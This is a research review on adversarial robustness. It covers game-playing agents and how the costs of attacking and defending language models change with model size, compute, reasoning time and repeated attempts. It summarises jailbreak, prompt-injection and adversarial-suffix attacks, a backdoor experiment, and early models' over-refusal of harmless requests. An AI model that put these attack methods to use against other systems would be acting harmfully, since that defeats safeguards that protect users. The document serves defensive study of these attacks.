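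*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a much stronger successor, Ataraxos, which combines regularised self-play with search and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. Training starts with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduces both together. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. The researchers spread the games over three weeks, told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt, and paid him a bonus for each win or draw, so he had time and reason to look for a weakness.

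This is a better test of robustness than a single match, but 20 games are very few compared with the roughly one million that the cyclic adversary played against KataGo. A trained adversary might still find a weakness in Ataraxos that Niemeijer missed.

### Do the specialised methods reduce exploitability?

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning algorithms on five games small enough to compute exact best responses but large enough to have between 6 and 27 million decision situations. The games were a version of liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Across 7,000 training runs, algorithms based on fictitious play, response oracles and CFR failed to beat ordinary self-play with standard policy-gradient methods, which make successful actions more likely. The version of DeepNash's algorithm they tested sometimes matched the standard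 methods but usually did worse. PSRO was erratic, and on one form of Hex it reached an equilibrium in some runs but not in others with the same settings.

The standard methods succeeded, but they include some regularisation of their own, since they reward unpredictability and limit the size of each update. The researchers also used a larger reward for unpredictability than is usual, so the results do not show that self-play is safe without regularisation. They tested only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious play, and stopped every run after 10 million steps, although preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving.

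The size of the games matters more for Go than these limits do. Ten million steps could in principle visit a fair share of 27 million situations, but no amount of play could visit a similar share of the positions in Go. A method that prevents cycling may be enough for the smaller games and still leave rare positions in Go unlearned.

Plain self-play also still produces very strong programs. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) took seven days on four graphics processors to train a program for a strategy game with hidden information. It beat the two best human players 189–67 and 32–18. Developers who only want to beat people have little incentive to train a population of exploiters as well.

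### What populations cost the defender

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested population training by training new adversaries against the finished agents, which is the test that matters most for security. They trained one main agent against n opponents that differed only in their random initialisation. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the main agent, so the method took n + 1 times as much computation as self-play.

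In laser tag, victims trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost on average to adversaries trained for fewer than 15 million. When victims trained against a population of 80 opponents, they became harder to exploit, and the adversary needed almost twice as many steps. But the defender's computation rose 81-fold, so the attack went from needing at most 60% of the defender's training steps to needing roughly 1.5%. These averages are noisy because some self-play victims happened to be robust, and attacks on them often became less effective with further training.

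Population training worked better in a simpler game, where one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out by watching. Training with only two opponents made the watching player significantly harder to exploit, and an adversary had to train for at least as long as that player to outperform it. Using 16 opponents brought no clear further gain.

Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends more on how many broad strategies a game has than on how many positions it has. If so, games with few strategies would need fewer opponents. Go may need many, if Wu is right that a Go program must learn a vast number of rings separately.

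Choosing which past adversaries to keep is a further problem. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, trained a controller for two wind turbines while an adversary falsified its sensor readings within set limits. They compared three schemes:

- a sequential arms race, in which each controller trained only against the latest adversary
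- a pool, in which it trained against all past adversaries and random sensor noise
- concurrent self-play, in which both learned at the same time

The best arms-race controller came first in the final comparison. Against the strongest adversaries from all three schemes, it produced at least 7.9% more power than turbines without coordinated steering. A controller trained only with random noise lost 39% in its worst case.

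This is thin evidence against the argument for remembering old opponents. The researchers picked the winning controller from a series whose quality varied widely. One arms-race controller could no longer handle random noise, and another could no longer work with accurate sensors. Each new adversary in the arms race consistently beat the controller it had trained against, so the 7.9% gain describes resistance only to a chosen set of existing attacks. Quick and colleagues expect different random seeds to give different results and doubt that any of the three schemes would ever converge.

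### When the attacker can change the game

All these methods assume that the rules stay the same. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied an attacker who can remove some of the victim's legal moves at chosen moments, as a hardware fault or a withdrawn software service might. In an enlarged version of Leduc hold'em with 5,531 decision situations for the victim, removing moves at random cost the victim 0.63 chips per hand, while an attacker that had learned which moves to remove cost it 3.00.

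Neural fictitious play did not prevent the damage. In a smaller version of the game, its losses rose from 0.13 to 1.89 per hand, compared with 0.89 under random removal, and did not recover with further training under the restrictions. Kujur argues that population diversity cannot restore the missing moves either. Some of this loss is unavoidable because even a perfect player does worse with fewer moves, so that part is not a gap in learning like KataGo's, whose adversaries win under the ordinary rules.

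### Has anyone tried these remedies in Go?

No published study appears to have applied response oracles, a league with exploiters or DeepNash's algorithm to a full-strength Go program. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues proposed using response oracles and DeepNash's algorithm to find strategies like the cyclic attack automatically and train programs to resist them. Go is too large for the exact form of CFR.

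Their own nine-round experiment comes closest. The victim's training data kept games from every earlier round, so the victim was in effect learning from a pool of past adversaries. But each new adversary started as a copy of the previous one and trained only against the latest victim, which may have kept it close to the ring attacks it already knew. A full response-oracle method would calculate a mixture of opponents each round, and could start some adversaries from scratch to encourage different attacks.

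At the nine rounds' average of 568 V100 days per adversary, training a population of 80 would take about 45,000 V100 days, roughly twice the compute of KataGo's original training, not counting the games needed to fill the table. DeepNash's algorithm would not need a population, but it would still learn from self-play games in which rings are rare. Of the two proposals, response oracles address Wu's explanation more directly, because they train opponents whose only task is to reach the positions that self-play misses.

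## How attack and defence costs change with model size and compute

The Go experiments mostly compared attack and defence compute for one size of program, so they cannot show whether larger models are easier or harder to defend. To find out, researchers need to run the same attack against a series of models that differ mainly in size and use the same defence.

### Earlier results on image classifiers

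Researchers first tried using more compute to strengthen defences in image classifiers, and the results were discouraging. For *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 classifiers to resist tiny changes to the pixels of small pictures. The best share of attacked pictures that a classifier still labelled correctly grew only as training compute to the power of 0.01. Ten times the compute would therefore multiply that share by about 1.02, raising 60% to about 61%.

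Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used compute more efficiently and reached 74% on the same set of pictures, a record at the time. They predicted that scores would level off near 90% and estimated that matching people would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with more than 10^21 for their best model. Some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits, so people scored only about 90% themselves, and part of the model's shortfall from 100% was due to a fault in the test.

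Both studies measured the resources needed to defend against an attack of fixed strength, but not how much harder an attacker has to work as the defence improves.

### Models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) varied attack compute, defence compute and model size together. It used two families of language models, Pythia, which is a research series in ten sizes, and Alibaba's more modern Qwen2.5. The models ranged from 7.6 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) in the smallest Pythia model to 14 billion in the largest Qwen2.5 model tested.

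For most of the experiments, the researchers turned the models into classifiers that choose between two answers. Two tasks were to decide whether an email was spam and whether a film review was positive. Two others were to judge which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful and which was more harmless. Two mechanical tasks were to check whether two passwords matched and to find the longer of two words. A seventh task tested whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 would answer harmful questions.

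An attack on a classifier succeeds if it turns a right answer into a wrong one, so there is no dispute about whether it has worked. The researchers counted only examples that the model had answered correctly before the attack, to avoid mistaking a lack of skill for a lack of robustness. Even tiny models can do some of these tasks, so the comparison could cover a thousandfold range of sizes. The smallest Pythia model classified 98% of emails correctly and the largest 99%.

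The three attacks, RandomToken, GCG and BEAST, each add a short string of mostly meaningless text to the end of the input. GCG is the strongest and needs access to the model's parameters.

### Size alone does not reliably help

Without a defence, larger models were sometimes more robust. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on word lengths size made no difference. Results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed, as size seemed to help on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

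The chat models did become steadily better at resisting attacks as they grew. Howe and colleagues think the difference arises because these models had already gone through safety training, and larger models learn more from the same amount of it.

Attack compute had a much more regular effect than model size. On most tasks, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grew roughly as a power of the compute used. If that power were 0.5, for instance, 100 times the compute would multiply the odds by ten, raising a 1% success rate to about 9% and a 50% success rate to about 91%. The attack kept improving throughout the tested range.

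Attacks on larger models take more compute in absolute terms, because each step of the search has to run the model. To separate this from real resistance, the researchers divided attack compute by the compute used for the model's pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text. Every Pythia model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so pretraining compute is proportional to model size, as is the compute for each attack step. A fixed number of steps therefore uses the same fraction of pretraining compute for every model. By this measure, larger models were still usually harder to attack, though not on every task.

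### Training the classifiers to resist

The defence was adversarial training, in rounds:

1. Attack 200 training examples with the current model as the target, and add the results to a growing pool.
2. Put together 1,000 examples from the pool and from 20,000 clean ones. At most 800 come from the pool, and the selection favours recent attacks and those the model handles worst.
3. Train the model on these examples, save a copy, and start again with a slightly longer attack.

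GCG ran for 8 steps per example at the start of training and 64 at the end. The researchers put the smallest models through 60 rounds and the largest through only 5, to spend similar amounts of compute on each. They then ran GCG afresh against saved copies of the models for up to 128 steps. This attack was adaptive in that it searched for new text against the finished defence, but it used the same method the models had trained against.

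On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further training brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to become equally robust, but they still used more compute overall because each example takes more compute to attack and train on.

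Training also protected models against some attacks they had not seen. Training against GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. When the attacker put its text nine tenths of the way through the input instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection, while some small ones stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the text came at the beginning. Training against RandomToken, a weak attack, lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but did little for large models.

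This resembles Go, where protection extended to some unfamiliar rings but not others. Here, unlike in Go, the protection extended further as the models grew, which is encouraging.

### What happens when both sides double their compute

The study's central graph plots attack compute against defence compute, with one line for each model size. The horizontal axis shows the compute used for adversarial training, and the vertical axis shows the compute per input that GCG needs to succeed 2% of the time. Both axes are logarithmic, so each doubling covers the same distance.

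The slope of a line shows how well the defence keeps up with the attack. With a slope of 1, doubling the defence compute doubles the attack compute needed. All the measured slopes were below 1, so doubling compute on both sides would favour the attacker.

If the slope is 0.5, the attack compute needed grows as the square root of defence compute. In this hypothetical example, an attack initially needs 10 units of compute against a defence that uses 100.

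| Times both sides have doubled | Defence compute | Attack compute needed | Attack compute available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 14 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 40 | 160 |

The defender has to quadruple its compute to double the compute an attacker needs. After both sides have doubled their compute four times, the attacker therefore has four times as much as a 2% success rate requires, and can use the surplus to succeed more often. Howe and colleagues found that scaling favoured the defender even less when the attack differed from the one used in training.

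The slope describes how attack and defence compute change relative to each other, not which is larger, so the defender could begin far ahead even if the slope is below 1. The two axes also measure different things, because the defender uses compute once to protect every input and the attacker uses it again for each one. In one comparison on the spam task, an attack on a single email used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute and worked half the time. Adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of pretraining compute cut the attack's success rate to under 10%. Attacking one email would take a tenth of the compute used for the defence, but attacking a thousand emails this way would take a hundred times as much as the defence.

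### Why defence could still win as models grow

The slope of each line describes a model of fixed size. Howe and colleagues also found that the lines for larger models sat higher and further to the left, meaning that attackers needed more compute for a given amount of defence. If this trend continued, they argue, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it, even though every line still had a slope below 1.

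How far the lines move is important. Suppose the developer of the invented model above builds one ten times larger and uses 1,000 units to defend it instead of 100. If the line didn't move, the attacker would need about 32 units, up from 10. To preserve the balance, the attacker would have to need ten times as much too, or 100 units, so the new line has to be a little more than three times as high as the old one. If it is only twice as high, the attacker gains from the growth in models, even though the graph shows the line moving in the defender's favour.

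This study therefore does not support the claim that model growth favours the attacker, since growth favoured the defender in its experiments. But the authors' long-run prediction extrapolates well beyond the model sizes they tested, and they present it as conditional on the trend continuing.

### The cost of reaching a fixed level of safety

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses the same data to measure how much defence compute it takes to make Pythia models of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, equally robust. Canale preregistered the analysis, publishing the method and the rule for interpreting the answer before looking at any results. Canale counted the compute spent on defence until a 128-step GCG attack on the spam task succeeded at most 10% of the time. This result also had to hold at the next saved copy of the model, and accuracy on ordinary emails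 had to be within two points of its starting value.

The compute needed for this defence grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needs about four times as much. Pretraining that model takes ten times as much compute, so defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to 0.03% across the sizes tested. The number of training examples needed also fell, by about 60% for each tenfold increase in size. For the other tasks, the exponents were between 0.35 and 0.49, though the one for word lengths was too uncertain for Canale to classify.

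This is compatible with the slopes because the two results cover different attacks. Canale's result has defence needing relatively less compute as models grow, against an attacker that always takes 128 steps, while the slopes show defence falling behind as the attacker takes more steps. The next table combines the two results in an invented example, using Canale's exponent and a slope of 0.5. Each cell gives the defence compute needed, with its share of pretraining compute in brackets.

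| Model | Attacker takes 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 (1%) | 400 (4%) | 1,600 (16%) |
| Ten times larger | 400 (0.4%) | 1,600 (1.6%) | 6,400 (6.4%) |

The defence takes a smaller share of compute as the model grows down each column of the table. Along each row, the attacker's compute doubles twice, and the defender has to quadruple its own each time.

The balance could also move towards defence in this example. Suppose the developer of the larger model uses 1% of pretraining compute on defence, the same share as for the small model, which comes to 1,000 units. At a slope of 0.5, the larger model can then withstand about 200 steps instead of 128. Each step takes ten times as much compute because the model is ten times larger, so the attack compute needed rises about 16-fold while the defence compute rises tenfold. Any exponent below 1 gives the defender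 some advantage of this kind, provided the slope is positive and does not get worse with model size.

Canale's result should not count as independent confirmation of the original study, because it comes from the same training runs. In those runs, the smallest models trained for 60 rounds against attacks that strengthened slowly, and the largest for 5 rounds against attacks that strengthened quickly. Canale thinks this difference probably exaggerated the cost for small models and so made the exponent too low. The four smallest models were trained the same way, and their exponent was 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to support a conclusion.

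The exponent applies only to one defence against one attack. For models trained against RandomToken instead of GCG, GCG's success rate stayed above 10% at every size, so Canale could not calculate an exponent.

A separate experiment in the same paper shows that defence is much easier when the attack is known. Canale gave Qwen2.5 models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off, and then tried to remove it with safety training. When the training examples included the phrase, between 128 and 256 were enough at all five sizes tested, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. When the examples left the phrase out, the backdoor survived 4,096 of them at four of the five sizes. The backdoor sat in a separate component that safety training could counteract but not change, which may have made it unusually persistent. Even so, the result resembles the one in Go, where patching an attack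 took little compute once somebody had found it.

### Cheap attacks on chat models

GCG takes a lot of compute against a large model because each step runs the model more than a hundred times. Many jailbreaks need far less. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the compute that three attacks needed to get harmful answers to half of a set of requests. The targets were chat versions of Qwen2.5, and the figures are averages per request, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

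| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20-fold |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold |
| JailBroken (ready-made disguises) | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold |

The researchers conclude that size protects well against GCG but hardly at all against ready-made disguises. However, most of the 20-fold rise in the compute GCG needs comes from running a bigger model, since the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger models also resisted GCG somewhat better. Its success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%, compared with a fall from 99% to 94% for the ready-made disguises.

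An attacker will choose the method that needs the least compute. Against the largest of these models, ready-made disguises needed about an eighteenth of the compute that GCG did, so a defence that only makes GCG harder to run barely raises the compute an attacker needs. Attackers can also save compute by searching on a small model and reusing what they find against a large one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues took text that GCG had found on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried it on a newer 8-billion-parameter model, it worked for 15% of requests. Searching longer on the small model soon stopped helping.

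Training made more difference than size in some tests. Ready-made disguises worked 50%, 67% and 90% of the time against three versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, saved after successive stages of training. In another model, extra safety training reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. The safety training had used natural-language requests, which look nothing like the strings GCG produces.

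The researchers tested existing chat models and did not train any of them against the three attacks. The results therefore show how model size affects the attacker's costs, but not what it would cost a developer to raise those costs.

### Reasoning time as a defence

Developers can also use compute to defend a model while it is in use, by letting a reasoning model write out more intermediate steps before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They did no adversarial training for these tests and did not tell the models what kind of attack to expect.

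Many of the tests used arithmetic. The model received a sum to solve, along with a block of text that its instructions told it to ignore. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model answer 42, or the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. One attack filled the block with dozens of examples of the wrong behaviour. In another, a second language model wrote attacks and revised them based on how they failed, up to 25 times.

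Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker put in more effort, but for a given amount of effort, the success rate generally fell towards zero as the model spent more time reasoning. The same happened in most tests where the model browsed a web page containing planted instructions. A little extra reasoning sometimes made attacks more successful at first, because a model needs to do some reasoning before it can carry out an instruction like multiplying by seven.

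The results were much weaker for requests to help with wrongdoing. The attacking model soon found innocent-sounding versions of these requests, and extra reasoning made little difference. Zaremba and colleagues argue that many of the answers did not clearly violate the model's rules, and that the problem was with the rules and the scoring. This is plausible for the examples they give, such as a historical account of how people plagiarised. But it does not solve the problem for developers, because real safety rules contain many such borderline cases.

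Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. They needed about 16 at each of the three levels in between, so the improvement was not steady. Each average is based on only 20 successful attacks.

Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. One prompt that the researchers tested persuaded o1-mini to think less, which made it easier to fool. Although more reasoning helps on average, attacks tended to succeed more often when a model reasoned for far longer than usual at a given setting. The researchers suspect that the model was stuck in unproductive loops in those cases.

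Extra reasoning is a defence similar to giving a Go program more visits, in that nobody has to find the attack first. But a developer pays for it on every request, whereas adversarial training is paid for once, and nearly all requests come from honest users. Those users may get better answers, so the expense is not purely for security, and developers can save the longest reasoning for requests where a mistake would be serious.

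Later studies have supported some of these findings and narrowed others. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and varied their reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With longer reasoning, QwQ-32B, one of the larger models, resisted about 75% of prompt injections, up from about 35%. It also became better at keeping secrets that its developer had put in its instructions. The prompts explicitly told the models not to follow other instructions, and the researchers think longer reasoning helped the models notice and apply that rule. For harmful requests, they again found almost no improvement.

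The gains also depended on hiding the reasoning from the attacker. If a secret or a harmful passage counts as a failure wherever it appears, each extra token is another chance to fail. With a chance of 1 in 10,000 per token, a failure would occur in about 1% of 100-token chains and 80% of 16,000-token chains. Wu and colleagues found this pattern when they examined the reasoning of one 14-billion-parameter model, whose measured resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning got longer. How much harm this does depends on the attack. A password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, but a model that mentions a planted instruction and then declines to follow it has still resisted the attack. Hiding the reasoning does not fully solve the problem, because some models use outside tools while they reason.

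Models do seem to refuse some harmful requests more often when they reason for longer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful meaning emerges only when a model combines pieces of a long text. Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium increased the share of safe responses from 27.0% to 64.6%. High effort raised it to 80.4% but more than doubled the length of the reasoning. The results probably differ from those of the earlier tests because the model had to work out what it was being asked, which reasoning helps with. Reasoning helps less when a model already understands a request but has no clear rule about it.

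Extra reasoning also gives limited protection against altered images. In tests, OpenAI's image-reading version of o1 gave wrong answers 46% of the time, and the longest reasoning reduced this only to 39%. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reasoning helps only when a model can still make sense of the attacked input. The researchers compared three image-reading models with different amounts of adversarial training, and added an instruction to ignore the text that the attacker was trying to exploit. The instruction made the most heavily trained model much harder to attack. It did not help the model without adversarial training, even when the researchers wrote the start of its answer to make it begin by obeying. In another model, extra reasoning added little robustness until they had trained its image-processing component to resist attacks.

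If McDonald and colleagues are right, developers cannot simply replace adversarial training with longer reasoning, because longer reasoning works best in models that have already had adversarial training. Their evidence comes from images, where tiny changes can make the input unreadable to a model. A jailbreak in plain English doesn't have that effect, so for many text attacks the model may already be able to read the input well enough for longer reasoning to help.

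### How far small classifiers can speak for frontier models

Canale's exponent comes from models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the original study's adversarial training stopped at 11.6 billion, so extending either result to the largest current models is risky even if the trend is real. For example, if protecting against one kind of attack costs 100 × N^0.3 and protecting against another costs N^1.2, where N is model size in arbitrary units, the total cost grows with an exponent of about 0.33 between sizes 1 and 10. Between 100 and 1,000 the exponent is 0.87, and it keeps rising towards 1.2. Measurements from only the small models would wrongly suggest that the relative cost of defence will keep falling. Canale proves that fits on small models underestimate growth at larger sizes whenever the total cost is a sum of such terms with different exponents. In the spam data the exponent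 seemed to rise with size, although the evidence fell just short of the usual statistical standard.

The task matters as much as the model's size. An attacker only has to flip a spam filter's yes-or-no answer, while a jailbreak has to get a long, accurate and harmful answer from the model. The attackers in these experiments could add only 10 or 25 tokens in a fixed place, a limit that real users do not face. On the other hand, GCG needs the model's parameters, which the companies behind most leading models keep private. Those companies also add filters and monitoring that the experiments left out. Howe and colleagues also note that GCG takes a lot of compute to produce training examples, so a method that needs less could improve the defender's slope.

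Larger models can also read longer inputs and learn more from them, which gives attackers more options, and experiments on classifiers cannot reveal such differences. Canale lists earlier studies of jailbreaks with mixed results. In one, models trained on human feedback became harder for people to break as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Another found no relation between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion. In a third, larger models needed fewer bad examples in their input before they began to imitate them. All these comparisons also depend on the attacker's ability and number of tries, and the classifier experiments tested only a few automated methods.

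The results apply most directly to the filters that companies place around their chat models, because many of these are classifiers and some are within the size range that the experiments covered. A developer who trains such a filter against one known attack can reasonably expect a larger version to need fewer examples and to cope better with slight variations of that attack. The failure against text placed at the start of the input is a reason not to expect much more without testing.

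## How success depends on the attacker's skill and number of attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is 0.1%, a thousand attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time.

In practice, success tends to rise more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that when the security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, strong prompt injections worked 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts with the same starting rate would have reached 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

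### Easy requests, hard requests and a power law

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how success grows when an attacker repeats a jailbreak many times. For many models, and for text, images and audio, the success rate S after N attempts per request roughly followed

−log S = a × N^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model and the type of input. When S is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to 1 − S, the share of requests that the model still resists. That share therefore shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut it in half.

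*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained where the power law comes from. Success on each of 159 harmful requests followed the formula for independent attempts, but the requests differed enormously in their chance of success, and averaging over them produced the power law. In the invented example below, both models fail on 3.4% of first attempts.

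| Attempts per request | Success rate if every request has a 3.4% chance | Success rate if a third have a 10% chance, a third 0.1% and a third 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 29% | 22% |
| 100 | 97% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 88% |

In the mixed case, nearly all the easy requests have succeeded after 100 attempts, and only the hard ones are left. A failure suggests that the request is hard, so the next attempt will probably fail too. Attempts on a varied set of requests therefore do not behave like independent ones. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer gets one quickly, but an attacker who needs a particular answer may have to try 100,000 times.

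Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law requires enough of these very hard requests. One small model, Llama 3 8B, had none because every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, and the attack success rate against it rose faster than any power law.

The law is only approximate for other models too. In Biroli's model (*Escaping Alignment*, 2026), the exponent b slowly increases with the number of attempts, so a forecast that keeps b fixed would underestimate a very persistent attacker. Hughes and colleagues had noticed a slight bend in the same direction for some models, including GPT-4o.

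Attempts can also depend on each other directly. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a count of attempts means little if many of them are near-copies, and recommends checking how many different responses they produce. But if an attacker learns from each failure, later attempts are better than earlier ones.

### What a single-attempt figure leaves out

An attack's success rate rises with repeated attempts, and a developer who publishes only the single-attempt rate leaves out how fast it rises, which varies a great deal. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran three automated attacks against two models. After 1,000 attempts per request, success rates ranged from 72% to 100%, depending on the attack, the model and the judge. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, one attack did worse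 than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, and led by 93% to 75% by the thousandth. A developer who ranked these two attacks by single-attempt success would have worked first on the one that succeeds less often over many attempts.

Making 1,000 attempts per request takes a lot of compute, so Feng and colleagues tried to predict the result from 100. The obvious way is to estimate each request's chance of success from its 100 attempts, then apply the formula for independent attempts. This was wrong by 12 percentage points on average, largely because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as if it could never succeed. Their own method estimates how the chances vary between requests, which gives an exponent α, and then uses

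share still resisted after N attempts = share still resisted after n attempts × (n / N)^α

The prediction's average error was 1.7 points. If a model still resists 40% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, it should resist about 20% after 1,000. The prediction applies only to an attacker who keeps using the same method.

More attempts also give an unreliable judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counted 1% of harmless answers as harmful, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on about 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each. In one experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) collected 100 responses to each request. A judge that searched for keywords counted every request as a success for the attacker, while a language-model judge counted half. They recommend that developers check their judges and report failures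 over repeated attempts.

Some published results now give success rates for different numbers of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 also break the rates down by setting and safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, prompt injections succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so a single overall figure would have been misleading for both settings.

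Later models did better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. In a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack worked in any of 129 scenarios. This is a gain for the defender, but zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of a little over 2%, and results for 15 attempts don't show what would happen after 1,000.

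Limiting how often each user can attempt an attack is less effective against prompt injection than against jailbreaks, because an attacker who plants text on a popular web page gets another attempt whenever someone's AI agent reads the page.

Even without an attacker, a rare failure becomes likely once a model has answered enough queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to predict how this risk grows with the number of queries, using a small set of test queries. The forecasts work best when future queries resemble the test queries, so they may be less accurate against attackers, who have a strong incentive to use different ones.

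None of these curves shows whether attacks get easier as models grow. Canale notes that such laws relate success to the attacker's effort, not to the size of the model. The same is true of the curves from Howe and colleagues, which relate success to attack compute for a classifier of fixed size.

### The gap in general ability

A more skilled attacker should need fewer attempts. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of skill by having language models attack each other. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers tested more than 600 pairs, using 22 attackers and 29 targets. They first removed the attackers' safety training, because models that have it often refuse to take part. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and the attack on a request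 counted as successful if any attempt worked.

The researchers measured general ability by a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were usually harder to break. If A is the attacker's score and T the target's, both as fractions, the capability gap is

gap = log(A / (1 − A)) − log(T / (1 − T))

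The gap is positive when the attacker is more capable. For a typical target, the success rate S followed an S-shaped curve:

log(S / (1 − S)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The table gives the success rates that this formula predicts.

| Attacker's exam score | Target scores 60% | Target scores 80% | Target scores 90% | Target scores 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 8% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 71% | 31% | 10% | 3% |
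| 90% | 91% | 65% | 31% | 11% |

Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human tester would score 89.8%, which is close to the bottom row of the table. People do not improve with each new model release, so their predicted success falls from about 91% against the weakest target to 11% against the strongest. By the same formula, older models that stay in use become easier to attack as attackers improve. Predicted success against an unchanged target that scores 60% rises from 31% to 91%. The researchers therefore advise developers to retest deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

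If attackers and targets improve together, the gap between them stays at zero and the predicted attack success rate stays at 31%. On this evidence, the trend depends on which side has the better model at the time, and AI progress does not by itself favour either side.

The forecast for people is the weakest part of the study, because no people took part. An exam score is a poor measure of a tester's persistence or inventiveness, and human testers can use AI tools. The lower rows of the table are also extrapolations, because the strongest attacker tested scored only 62%. The curve did predict results fairly well for leading commercial models that the researchers left out when fitting it.

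Safety training can also outweigh general ability. Four early models in Meta's Llama series resisted attackers far more capable than they were, although some were also known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the usual trend.

More attempts can make up for a lack of some kinds of skill. When Panfilov and colleagues gave an attacker a better judge for choosing its most promising attempt, that attempt succeeded more often, but the better judge made almost no difference when all 25 attempts counted.

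### Small attackers trained for the purpose

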